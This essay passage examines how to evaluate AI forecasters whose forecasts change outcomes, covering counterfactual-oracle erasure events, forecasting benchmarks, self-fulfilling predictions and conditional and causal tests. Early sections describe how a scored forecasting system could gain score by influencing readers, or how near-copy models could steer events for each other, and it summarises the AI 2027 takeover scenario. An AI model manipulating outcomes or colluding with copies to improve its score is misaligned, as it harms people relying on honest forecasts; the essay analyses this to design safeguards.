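To create this incentive, a random device occasionally hides the answer from all users, in what *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) calls an "erasure event". The system is scored only on hidden answers, so it can't improve its score by influencing readers. This method suits warnings well because it doesn't lower the system's score when people act on a forecast and stop it from coming true. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that have this effect.

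In an example from Hudson, an intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score when staff read it | Expected Brier score when hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.09 |

If staff read every forecast and every forecast is scored, the model gets its best score by forecasting exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. If only the forecasts hidden from staff are scored, the model gets its best score by forecasting 90%, and the patients whose forecasts are published get extra care.

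But some patients die because their warnings are hidden. If the unit hides 1% of the forecasts for 10,000 such patients, about 90 of the 100 affected patients die instead of 20. Hiding the forecasts gives the hospital 100 usable scores and causes about 70 additional deaths.

The method rewards the model for predicting what happens when nobody reads the forecast, but people might still act without it. In the example of the hospital running out of beds, the correct answer would be 50% rather than the 70% expected if nobody acts, because the city might have opened the extra ward anyway. Even 50% could be slightly off if staff notice that the system is silent and watch their patients more closely.

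*Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that safety depends on the exact hypothetical situation used, how the model represents it, and whether several such systems interact. If two similar models forecast the same events but their answers are hidden at different times, people can still read one answer while the other is hidden. The hidden forecast is then scored on events that a near-copy has influenced, and the models could steer events for each other. It is safest to hide all the answers at the same time.

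*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasure happens only inside the system's planning. Users can always read the answer, so nobody misses a warning. But the evaluator has no cases in which the answer was actually hidden, and has to trust the system's own model of what would happen if nobody read it.

### Where each method works

| Method | One-off pandemic warning | Hospital risk model used thousands of times | Language model advising one decision maker |
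| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions with weighted scores | No: a government won't draw lots over a lockdown | Yes, if doctors are unsure which treatment is better, as in a clinical trial | Only for repeated choices that the person would leave to chance |
| Payment by results | Encourages good advice if the government can put a number on its goals | Yes, with an agreed measure such as survival, but it doesn't measure accuracy well | Yes, if the goal is measurable, such as profit |
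| Estimated error | No: there is only one case | Yes, with enough similar patients under each treatment | Only if similar decisions recur |
| Competing forecasters | Encourages honesty if the forecasters have the same information and don't collude | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, on the same conditions |
| Hidden forecasts | No: the government would miss the warning | Possible, but only ethical if missing a forecast does little harm | Only for repeated, low-stakes questions |

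For a one-off pandemic warning, payment by results and competition can encourage honesty beforehand, but no method can show afterwards how accurate the warning was. Even these two become unreliable if the public reacts to the forecast directly, because they assume, as random decisions do, that the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision maker's action. Estimating the error and hiding forecasts don't need this assumption, but the first requires repeated cases and the second requires not publishing the forecast. None of these methods therefore covers a single public warning that leads people to stay at home on their own initiative.

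In the hospital example, none of the methods can check the predicted risk without treatment if doctors always treat patients with a certain condition, even without a forecast. Making treatment decisions at random would allow this check in principle, but it would deny some patients a treatment that their doctors consider necessary.

Competition is the only method left when a language model advises someone on a unique decision, such as whether to emigrate, and the person can't put a number on how good a result would be. This method depends on a second model that knows as much as the first and doesn't collude with it.

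## Do the benchmarks for AI forecasters test forecasts that people act on?

Benchmarks for AI forecasters hardly ever test forecasts that people act on. Researchers test language models either on events that are already over or in tournaments where almost nobody who could change the outcome sees the forecast in time. The best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters on these tests, but the scores measure skill at predicting events that the forecast doesn't affect. The tests don't cover cases where, for example, a government acts on a system's warnings.

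### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Epoch AI points out that no model can have seen the answers in training, because all the questions concern the future. Half of the overall score comes from "dataset" questions, which software generates from records such as share prices, interest rates and armed conflicts. The other half comes from "market" questions, which the organisers take from forecasting platforms and prediction markets (exchanges where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability).

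The results appear on a scale called the Brier Index:

100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight earns 100, and answering 50% every time earns 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gave the standings in October:

| Forecaster | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
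| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

The specialised systems are usually ordinary language models inside a program that searches for news, queries several models and combines their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several of these systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system had also overtaken the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

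However, the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different ones. The organisers adjust for difficulty but acknowledge that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork is known to help them. The objection is fair, although Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services.

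### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus avoids the problem of different questions in its own benchmark, FutureEval. Each season, a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. Zero is a tie. The results up to summer 2026 come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last column of the table translates each average into a single yes-or-no question on which the Pros gave 70% to the actual outcome.

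| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The Pros' lead in the two 2026 seasons is not statistically significant, but four of the ten Pros each beat every bot in the summer season. The bots' apparent decline in 2025 may be partly due to a change in the questions. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and according to Metaculus, the Pros tend to lead by more on other types.

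Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to anyone. Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a bot finished third in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026), who works with the company behind that bot, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. Those standings were interim, and luck matters a good deal because a single Cup has only about fifty questions. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

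### Forecasts without an audience

In the spring 2026 season of FutureEval, Metaculus opened questions to the bots one at a time, for an hour and a half each. It hid the bots' forecasts while each question was open and kept the Pros' tournament private throughout. One question was whether OpenAI would file a first registration statement for a share offering by 15 March. There were 173 bots, and nobody at OpenAI could have been waiting for one bot's forecast to decide whether to file.

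Metaculus hid the forecasts to stop the bots from copying the Pros, but this also keeps the forecasts from having almost any influence on events. In effect, FutureEval scores only forecasts that nobody reads, as in the proposal for a counterfactual Oracle, so a bot can't improve its score by steering the outcome. Even if a bot had some influence, its rivals would benefit too, because Metaculus scores each bot relative to the others on the same question.

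This makes FutureEval a clean test of one of the four readings of a probability: what will happen if the forecast stays hidden. In the hospital example, that probability was 50%. A predictor that gave 50% for many such hospitals would do as well as possible on a hidden-forecast benchmark. But if the city started to read the forecasts and reacted in the gradual way assumed earlier, a published 50% would raise the chance of opening the extra ward to about 76%. The risk of running out of beds would then fall to about 32%, making the forecast 18 points too high.

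The Metaculus Cup differs slightly because it is on a public website that displays the crowd's combined forecast. But any one bot contributes little to that forecast, since more than a thousand people took part in the spring.

### Backtests

In a backtest, researchers score a forecaster on questions whose answers they already know, while withholding later information from it. This gives them thousands of results in a day instead of a few hundred in a season. However, the forecast cannot influence the outcome, because it is made afterward.

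The well-known weakness of backtests is leakage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information can reach a model in many ways, making the results hard to trust. A search engine may return an article updated after the event, or the model may have learned the answer in training. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer doesn't help much. In a review of research on AI forecasting, Metaculus (2026) cites a 52% gap in Brier scores between models that were pretending and models that really didn't know. Metaculus also distrusts claims of superforecaster-level accuracy that rest on backtests.

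Paleka and colleagues also warn that it is difficult to extrapolate from a test to real-world forecasting. One difficulty is that forecasts can influence outcomes, and this would remain even in a backtest with no leaks. The outcomes in a backtest reflect people's reactions only to the forecasts that were public at the time. For example, case numbers from autumn 2020 partly reflect what people did after reading that autumn's projections. Even if a language model learned to predict those numbers very well, its record would not show what would happen if health officials read its forecasts instead.

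### When influence is small enough to ignore

Most weather questions are safe because the forecast can't affect the outcome, and so are questions about events that finish before anyone can react. In many cases between these and the hospital, the forecast has some effect, and whether it matters depends on the size of the effect.

Suppose a forecaster correctly gives the probability that an event would have if the forecast were not published, and publication then moves the true probability by d. The expected Brier score gets worse by d², apart from any change in how predictable the event is.

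| Shift caused by publication | Added error | For comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 points | 0.0006 | The gap between 68.9 and 68.8 on the Brier Index |
| 12.6 points | 0.016 | A year of progress by language models on ForecastBench |
| 18 points | 0.032 | Two years of progress |

The yearly rate of progress comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025). By this measure, an evaluator can ignore shifts of a point or two unless the contest is extremely close. A shift as large as the hospital's would outweigh the differences between most systems on the leaderboard.

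The simplest way to keep the shift small is to keep the horizon short. Bracher and colleagues did this in their study of Covid-19 forecasts for Germany and Poland in autumn 2020. Teams forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead, but the evaluation concentrated on the first two weeks because changes in restrictions affected those weeks less. Next week's cases and deaths come mostly from infections that have already happened.

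How short a forecast's horizon needs to be depends on how quickly people can change the outcome. A week is short for Covid-19 deaths but very long for a bank run, since depositors can empty a bank in a day. Share prices can react within seconds. ForecastBench's questions have horizons from a week to ten years, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, though mostly the shorter ones have resolved so far. Limiting every question to one week would prevent forecasts from changing some outcomes but not others.

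Short-horizon forecasts also don't provide early warning. A system that has proved accurate a week ahead may be much less accurate a year ahead, when people have time to act on its forecast and make it wrong.

### AI systems that trade

People have begun to use AI forecasts outside tournaments. Alexander met the founder of one start-up who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The founder of another said its system was beating the stock market by 25%. These are founders' accounts of their own products, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it. The first founder said he could not repeat his result because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar systems were now competing for what was left.

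If that is true, AI trading is changing market prices, since mispriced bets disappear as traders buy them. But changing a price doesn't necessarily change the event being forecast. For example, a bet on snowfall has no effect on how much snow falls. A trade affects the outcome only if the question is about a price, as ForecastBench's questions on shares are, or if people who can affect the event act on the price.

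Trading may also make AI forecasts less independent of the markets than they look. When ForecastBench's organisers showed market prices to GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, its forecasts correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 answers copied them exactly. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* backtested an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system did as well as the market, and it wrote in its reasoning for one meeting that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment, which describes both cases, notes that nobody has explored how much the top systems on ForecastBench rely on market prices.

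Copying a market price is harmless if other people set it, but if AI systems also help set it, a mistaken forecast could move the price and then seem to be confirmed by it. The copying and the founders' stories are evidence for parts of this loop, but nobody has measured the whole loop.

### Do public probabilities change what people do?

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that public prices can change the outcomes they forecast. Many donors may privately doubt a candidate without acting on it, because none of them knows whether the others agree. If they all see a public price of 20%, and know that the others have seen it too, they can abandon the candidate together. The price could also be self-defeating, for example if it alarms supporters into giving more.

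The argument uses price records from the 2024 US presidential election. After Joe Biden's poor debate performance in June, the price on the prediction market Polymarket of a bet that he would withdraw rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. He did withdraw, but the donors and officials who abandoned him had also watched the debate. Nechepurenko claims only that the market became part of the information they used to judge his chances, not that it caused their panic.

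Nechepurenko also proposes an index of how much social force a price movement has, which is higher when the movement lasts and when many traders agree on it. The price of a Trump victory rose by about 11 points after the debate and again after the July assassination attempt. Four hours later, the rise after the debate had shrunk to 2 points, while the rise after the assassination attempt was intact. The index therefore predicts that the later rise had a stronger effect on the behaviour of donors and journalists, but the evidence for this consists only of trades. Testing the prediction would require measuring how much the outcome changes for each point of change in the price. Nechepurenko acknowledges this, and cites earlier research that found the effects of public forecasts on behaviour to be mixed and often overstated.

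Direct measurements are rarer and come from artificial settings. In Naito and Shirado's game, players increasingly took both boxes when the supposed AI kept predicting they would, but the game is very different from an election.

Meanwhile, AI probabilities are becoming public. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, now publishes AI forecasts beside those of experts. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) includes the reasoning of three commercial systems. A benchmark could learn something from such cases if its organisers published some forecasts at random and kept similar ones hidden. The difference between the two groups' outcomes would measure the influence directly, which the current benchmarks can't do. (Whether a model can predict what a decision would cause is a separate question, which researchers are testing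 with conditional questions and simulations such as ForecastBench-Sim.)

Alexander gives an example of a forecast that could easily fulfil itself. He asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People in his own movement were putting their money and energy into such a treaty, and he admits to "an 'uh oh' moment" when he saw the number. He did not give up, but if enough funders did, there would be no treaty and the two forecasts would get nearly perfect Brier scores of 0.0001 and 0.0005. An evaluator could not tell from those scores whether the treaty had ever been possible.

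### Many users and similar errors

One person who asks a chatbot about a bank has almost no influence on the bank, but a million people who get the same answer could have as much influence as a front-page story, even if no one publishes the forecast. Their influence depends on whether different models give similar answers and whether people act on them.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old) on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Each error was the model's forecast minus the outcome, 0 or 1. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

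A correlation of 0.77 does not support a conclusion that strong. Each error is the difference between a forecast and the same outcome, so the errors will be correlated even if the models have no bias in common. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of exactly 1, because their errors would be identical. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

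To find out whether people had absorbed these errors, Spiro looked at 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts. But they also moved towards the truth, as they should when news arrives, and after Spiro adjusted for this, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with forecasts from soon after February 2023, when few people were in the habit of asking a chatbot. Although the result is reassuring about Metaculus users in early 2023, it is very weak evidence about the public in 2026.

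Even a clear effect would have shown only that models influence other forecasters. Researchers would still need a separate test to find out whether models influence bank runs or elections.

### AI 2027

The people who build, fund and regulate AI follow forecasts about it unusually closely. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander (who wrote the accounts of AI forecasters above) and three co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and far surpass human abilities by the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings. In the "race" ending, developers continue because they fear China, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, developers stop to fix the systems' goals, and people stay in control.

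The authors said they aimed to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. They also hoped to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future. Those aims can conflict. If the debate led governments to slow AI development in 2026, the scenario would have done some good, but its dates would be wrong.

So far the authors have been able to grade the scenario much like an ordinary forecast. Early in 2026 they compared its predictions for 2025 with events, and estimated that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Readers' reactions are unlikely to explain this gap. Nine months is little time for a scenario to change laws or the construction of data centres, so the predictions for 2025, like a two-week Covid-19 forecast, covered too short a period for reactions to change the outcome much. If the scenario did encourage more investment, that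 would have made the gap smaller.

The later dates don't have this protection. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). All the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, even the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

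Good scores on ordinary questions don't show how much to trust anyone's forecasts of AI. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it did. This looks like an ordinary forecasting error, since a low forecast that few mathematicians had read is very unlikely to have caused the breakthrough.

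### A forecast that became a target

A forecast of rapid AI progress can also help bring that progress about. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their survey for the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was largely drafted by language models and doesn't estimate the size of either effect for AI.

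Their historical example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, which helped chipmakers, investors and governments plan together. Gordon Moore said it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind unless it kept up that pace.

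Judged on accuracy alone, Moore's law would rank among the best technology forecasts ever made. It is hard to say how much of that accuracy was foresight. The roadmaps and Moore's own account are good evidence that companies used the law as a target, but nobody can observe how the chip industry would have developed without it. The target can't be the whole explanation, since companies would have missed a target of doubling every week. They could make the law true only because it was close to what engineers could achieve.

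The same could happen with AI timelines. Here is how an evaluator might treat the November forecast at the end of 2027:

| What happens | Plain score | Fairer treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI arrives, with no deliberate slowdown | Hit | Hit, but weaker evidence for the authors' reasoning if such forecasts drew in the investment that made it possible |
| It doesn't arrive, with no deliberate slowdown | Miss | Miss |
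| It doesn't arrive, after a substantial deliberate slowdown | Miss | No score, because the forecast's condition failed |
| It arrives despite a substantial deliberate slowdown | Hit | No score for the stated forecast, though it suggests that the authors were too cautious |

Defenders of a failed forecast would want to place it in the third row, and the words "substantial" and "deliberate" are vague enough to let them argue for this. One company might delay a model for three months because of safety tests, or a government might restrict chip exports for military reasons. An evaluator would need to know in advance whether either counts. A usable definition might name the largest developers, specify how far their spending on computing must fall below the current trend, and require evidence that they or a government chose the cut, which would exclude cuts caused by electricity shortages.

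As with the epidemic scenarios, the authors could close the remaining gap by publishing a probability for the slowdown itself. Without one, no one can score the scenario's two endings, because nothing in them would be wrong whether or not developers slowed down.

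## Do conditional questions show whether an AI knows what a decision would cause?

A decision maker needs to know what each option would lead to, but ordinary tournaments and backtests don't test whether an AI can predict this. In a conditional question, the forecaster gives one probability of an outcome if an action happens and another if it doesn't. Forecasting platforms score only the answer whose condition came true, and even if both answers are perfectly accurate, they may not show what the action would cause. Researchers can get better evidence from randomised trials and from simulated worlds, where they can observe what happens both with and without the action.

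### How platforms score a conditional question

Metaculus launched "conditional pairs" in February 2023. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (Metaculus, 2023) describes them as a step towards helping people "quantify and understand the impact of particular events and policy decisions". Each pair links two yes-or-no questions, a parent and a child, and forecasters give the probability of a "yes" to the child for each answer to the parent. In the launch example, the parent was whether Microsoft's search engine Bing would reach a 5% market share by March 2024. The child was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Forecasters put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't.

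Suppose Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops. Metaculus scores the 44% like any other forecast and annuls the 56%. A Brier score would be 0.31 whether the forecaster had put 1% or 99% on the annulled branch. Metaculus never scores the 12-point gap between the two answers, which is what someone interested in Bing's effect would want to know.

Conditional prediction markets return the bets if the condition fails. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, points out that traders therefore have little reason to bet in a market whose condition fails 99% of the time. A language model will answer however unlikely the condition is, but when the condition is very unlikely, people will rarely be able to check the answer.

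### An accurate forecast that misleads

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, published in August 2026, shows how conditional questions can mislead even if the forecaster is good. Its author, Tom Liptay, asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 for the chance that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. The model's estimate was 62% if a US law paused the training of the most advanced AI models before the end of 2026, and 8% without such a law.

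The model's written reasoning does not support the conclusion that a pause would make a disaster almost eight times more likely, which is what these numbers would mean if taken as advice. The model's forecast gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing. According to its reasoning, a government so opposed to regulation would pass such a law within weeks only if something had gone badly wrong. A world with the law was "overwhelmingly a world reached through a shock", and the shock would also make the damage likely.

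Here are invented numbers that reproduce the model's three figures, although in this example the law reduces the danger. They describe 10,000 possible futures.

| | Futures | Futures in which the law passes | Risk of disaster with the law | Risk without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock | 400 | 132 | 70% | 80% |
| No shock | 9,600 | 18 | 3% | 6% |

The law passes in 150 futures, or 1.5%. Disaster strikes in 62% of those 150, because 132 of them contain a shock. Shocks are rare in the other 9,850 futures, where the risk is 8%. But if somebody imposed the law in all 10,000 futures, the risk would be 5.7%, compared with 9.0% if somebody blocked it in all 10,000. So P(Y | A) is 62% and P(Y | do(A)) is 5.7%.

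A policymaker needs the 5.7%, but a forecaster gets a better expected score under a proper scoring rule by answering 62%. In the futures where the law passes, a forecast of 62% has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.55 for a forecast of 5.7% (lower is better). An evaluator who scored many questions like this would prefer the forecaster whose answers are more misleading for policy.

### Dynomight's argument and some partial fixes

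In 2022 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Prediction market does not imply causation* that conditional markets have the same problem as observational studies. Suppose a market gives a higher probability of rising carbon emissions if a climate treaty becomes law. The treaty might increase emissions, or it might do nothing and rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding it.

A hidden common cause can have the same effect. One real market, using internet points instead of money, implied an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and 5.4% if it didn't. Dynomight thinks the no-fly zone itself would probably have raised the risk. But declaring one could also have revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks. When Metaculus launched conditional pairs, it suggested questions where one event causes the other or where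 a single factor causes both.

Returning the bets causes a further distortion if the decision depends on the market price. In an example adapted from Dynomight, a funder backs any project whose price is above 25%. One project's price is 30%, and a trader thinks its true chance of success is 20%. If the trader is right, the price will probably fall below 25%, the funder will drop the project, and the trader will only get the stake back. If the trader is wrong, the project will go ahead and the trader will probably lose. Pessimists therefore don't bet, and the price remains too high.

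Dynomight goes through several fixes, each with a weakness:

| Fix | What can still go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Ask only where nothing else links the action and the outcome | If this judgement is mistaken, the answers are meaningless |
| Sometimes choose the action at random | Somebody has to accept random decisions |
| Count only near-random cases, such as an election decided by very few votes | A close result may itself change events, for example by causing riots |
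| Ask about an action next month and an outcome two years later | The outcome can't have caused the action, but a hidden factor may have caused both |
| Ask separately for each state of a suspected common cause, such as a recession | The questions must cover every common cause and nothing that the action itself affects |

Making decisions at random is the most reliable fix, but it has the drawbacks described earlier. The last fix would work in the invented example, because answers to separate questions about futures with and without a shock would show that the law lowers the risk in both. But whoever wrote the questions would have to think of the shock first.

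### Decision forecasts

FutureSearch's fix is to change the instructions given to the AI. For a "decision forecast", the company tells its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and influencing a decision that is due soon. The forecaster should treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count every consequence, including how other people react. For example, a public grant might attract other funders. The instructions include no causal diagram or list of factors to hold constant. A model that follows them should stop treating the decision as evidence about the world, so in the invented example it would answer 5.7% instead of 62%.

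Liptay says that four things have to be true for this to work:

- A specific person is deciding. With a committee, the forecaster starts to reason about what would make its members agree.
- That person supplies the background information.
- The decision is soon, so the forecaster doesn't have to predict how the world will change beforehand.
- The decision is hard to reverse. Otherwise "no" this month may just mean "yes" next month.

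A law passed by Congress clearly fails the first condition, and Liptay notes that FutureSearch didn't fix the pause example. Yet the company's *Forecast a Decision* documentation recommends the method whenever somebody decides, including "a regulator or a government", which is much broader than the four conditions allow.

Liptay acknowledges that the method is "not grounded in theory but in practice", and judges from reading the model's reasoning that the method works as well as a great human adviser. The company also calls the underlying forecaster validated. Its benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *BTF-3*, is a backtest of 1,907 questions in which the AI searches a frozen copy of the internet. A good result there is evidence that the forecaster can predict what happened, but not that it can predict what would have happened if somebody had decided differently.

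The causal answers have had much weaker tests. In *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee applied the method to 18 funding proposals. One came from ControlAI, which wanted 250 parliamentarians from G7 countries other than the US to back its campaign statements by the end of 2028. The forecaster gave this a 39% chance with no grant, 54% with $250,000 and 70% with $1 million. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. Even in 2029, ControlAI will have received only one of the three amounts, so the predicted 31-point benefit of the $1 million grant will still be unobserved.

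FutureSearch's *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* reports two checks that didn't require waiting for the outcomes. The forecaster estimated earnings per share in three years at eight large companies, both if the board kept the chief executive and if it replaced them. One check was to repeat the forecasts, and for seven of the eight companies, the gap between the two estimates was within 30 cents of the gap in the first run. This test is necessary because a gap that changed at random would be useless, but a forecaster with a fixed, mistaken belief about firing chief executives would also pass it.

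For the other check, FutureSearch asked for the same earnings without mentioning a decision, expecting answers close to those for keeping the chief executive. At four of the eight companies, the plain forecast differed from the forecast for keeping the chief executive by at least as much as the estimated effect of replacing them. Boeing's median forecast was $7.13 if the board kept its chief executive, $5.93 if it replaced him, and $5.93 when no decision was mentioned. FutureSearch found the results reassuring because the differences were small relative to the forecasts' uncertainty. The estimated effects could still be sound, since forecasting both options together cancels some of the noise, but neither check compares a causal answer with an actual outcome.

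### Checking whether the answers fit together

Another test that needs no waiting is whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested ten logical rules, two of which apply directly to conditional pairs. For the pause example, they are

P(law and disaster) = P(law) × P(disaster | law)

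P(disaster) = P(law) × P(disaster | law) + P(no law) × P(disaster | no law).

Under the second rule, Opus 5's answers imply that the chance of a disaster is 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% = 8.8%. If the model answered 20% when asked without any condition, at least one of its answers would be wrong. To compare violations of different rules, the researchers calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent answers.

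More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, and for some checks on conditional probabilities the correlation was above 0.9. The checks can therefore expose a careless forecaster years before its questions resolve, and they can be used even when a question's condition is never met. They are less useful as a target, because adjusting a model's answers to make them more consistent didn't improve its accuracy.

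But the rules only test whether probabilities are coherent, so Opus 5's misleading 62% can pass even though it isn't the causal answer. The correct causal answer, 5.7%, would fail, because 1.5% × 5.7% is 0.09%, while the law and the disaster occur together in 0.93% of the futures. The second rule also barely limits answers about unlikely actions. If the model had said 6% instead of 62%, the overall chance of a disaster would fall only from 8.8% to 8.0%.

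### ForecastBench-Sim

Researchers can observe both branches if they can copy the world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) does this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations found cities, develop technology, collect gold and fight each other. The computer plays every civilisation. At turn 60 the researchers save the game and convert it into a report with maps, a history of events, and tables of each civilisation's cities, money and technologies. Models then forecast the state of the game 30 to 210 turns later, such as whether a civilisation called Komi will have more than 25 cities at turn 240.

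To test a decision, Lee and colleagues copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy, and play on. They tell the model about the change, ask the same kinds of questions, and score its answers against the altered game with the same scoring rules. Because they made the change themselves, no hidden shock could have caused it. The questions are therefore about P(Y | do(X)), and no branch is void.

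The two interventions were switching a civilisation's government to a republic and giving it 500 gold. The gift is large, since the richest civilisation in the sample report had 455 gold at turn 60.

Their main measure, the intervention gain, compares two forecasts with one outcome:

gain = error of the original forecast − error of the revised forecast,

where both errors come from the altered game. Suppose a model gives a civilisation a 30% chance of having more than 600 gold at turn 90, and raises this to 80% when told about the gift. If the civilisation does have that much in the altered game, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.04, a gain of 0.45.

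For all nine models, telling the model about either intervention moved its forecasts closer, on average, to what then happened. The average gains ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

This is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than it sounds, because the gain doesn't compare the altered game with the original one. Suppose an event has a 60% chance in both games, so the intervention does nothing. A model that gives 40% at first and 50% after being told about the intervention has an expected gain of 0.03, about the same as some of the published gains. It predicted an effect that doesn't exist, but the revision happened to correct an unrelated error. The models had plenty of errors to correct, since their average Brier scores on ordinary questions about the unaltered games ranged from 0.220 to 0.313. At least one did worse than the 0.25 it would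 have scored by answering 50% every time.

Lee and colleagues also ran a placebo test on Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't one of the nine models.

| What the model heard | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| No condition | 0.169 |
| A condition that changes nothing | 0.165 |
| The switch to a republic | 0.360 |

The empty condition made almost no difference, so the model was responding to the content of the intervention rather than the word "if" alone. But its score of 0.360 is far worse than the 0.25 it would have received for always answering 50%, so many of its forecasts about the republic must have been confidently wrong.

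The score may have got worse because the model predicted far larger changes to the republic than occurred, or different ones. Or the altered game may have been harder to predict, in which case the original forecasts would have scored badly there too. Lee and colleagues don't specify which game they used to calculate the 0.169 score. If it was the unaltered one, the model could still have had a positive gain, like the other nine, despite its poor score. If it was the altered one, information about the intervention made its forecasts much worse. In either case, the test shows that the model changed its forecasts in response to the intervention, but not that it understood the consequences.

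### A larger test of effects

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, used the same game to measure effects directly. They continued each saved game in four copies: one unchanged, one unchanged as a repeat, one with a real edit, and one with a placebo edit that should hardly matter. The real edits were of eleven kinds, including changes to a civilisation's treasury, its cities and its attitude to its neighbours. For each one, the researchers compared the effect that a model predicted with the difference between the copies:

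score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects) / (total size of the real effects).

A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one that always predicts no effect scores 0. If an edit adds 100 gold and a model predicts 250, the score is 1 − 150/100 = −0.5, even though the model correctly predicts an increase.

In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero. Claude Opus 5, the model in the pause example, scored highest at −0.08, and nine of the others fell below −0.3. Luck in the game limits even a forecaster with complete knowledge to about 0.39, but it can't explain negative scores, since predicting no effect would have earned zero. Most models predicted the direction of effects better than chance, but the models predicted the size poorly and changed their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. This casts doubt on how far the placebo result for Opus 4.5 would generalise.

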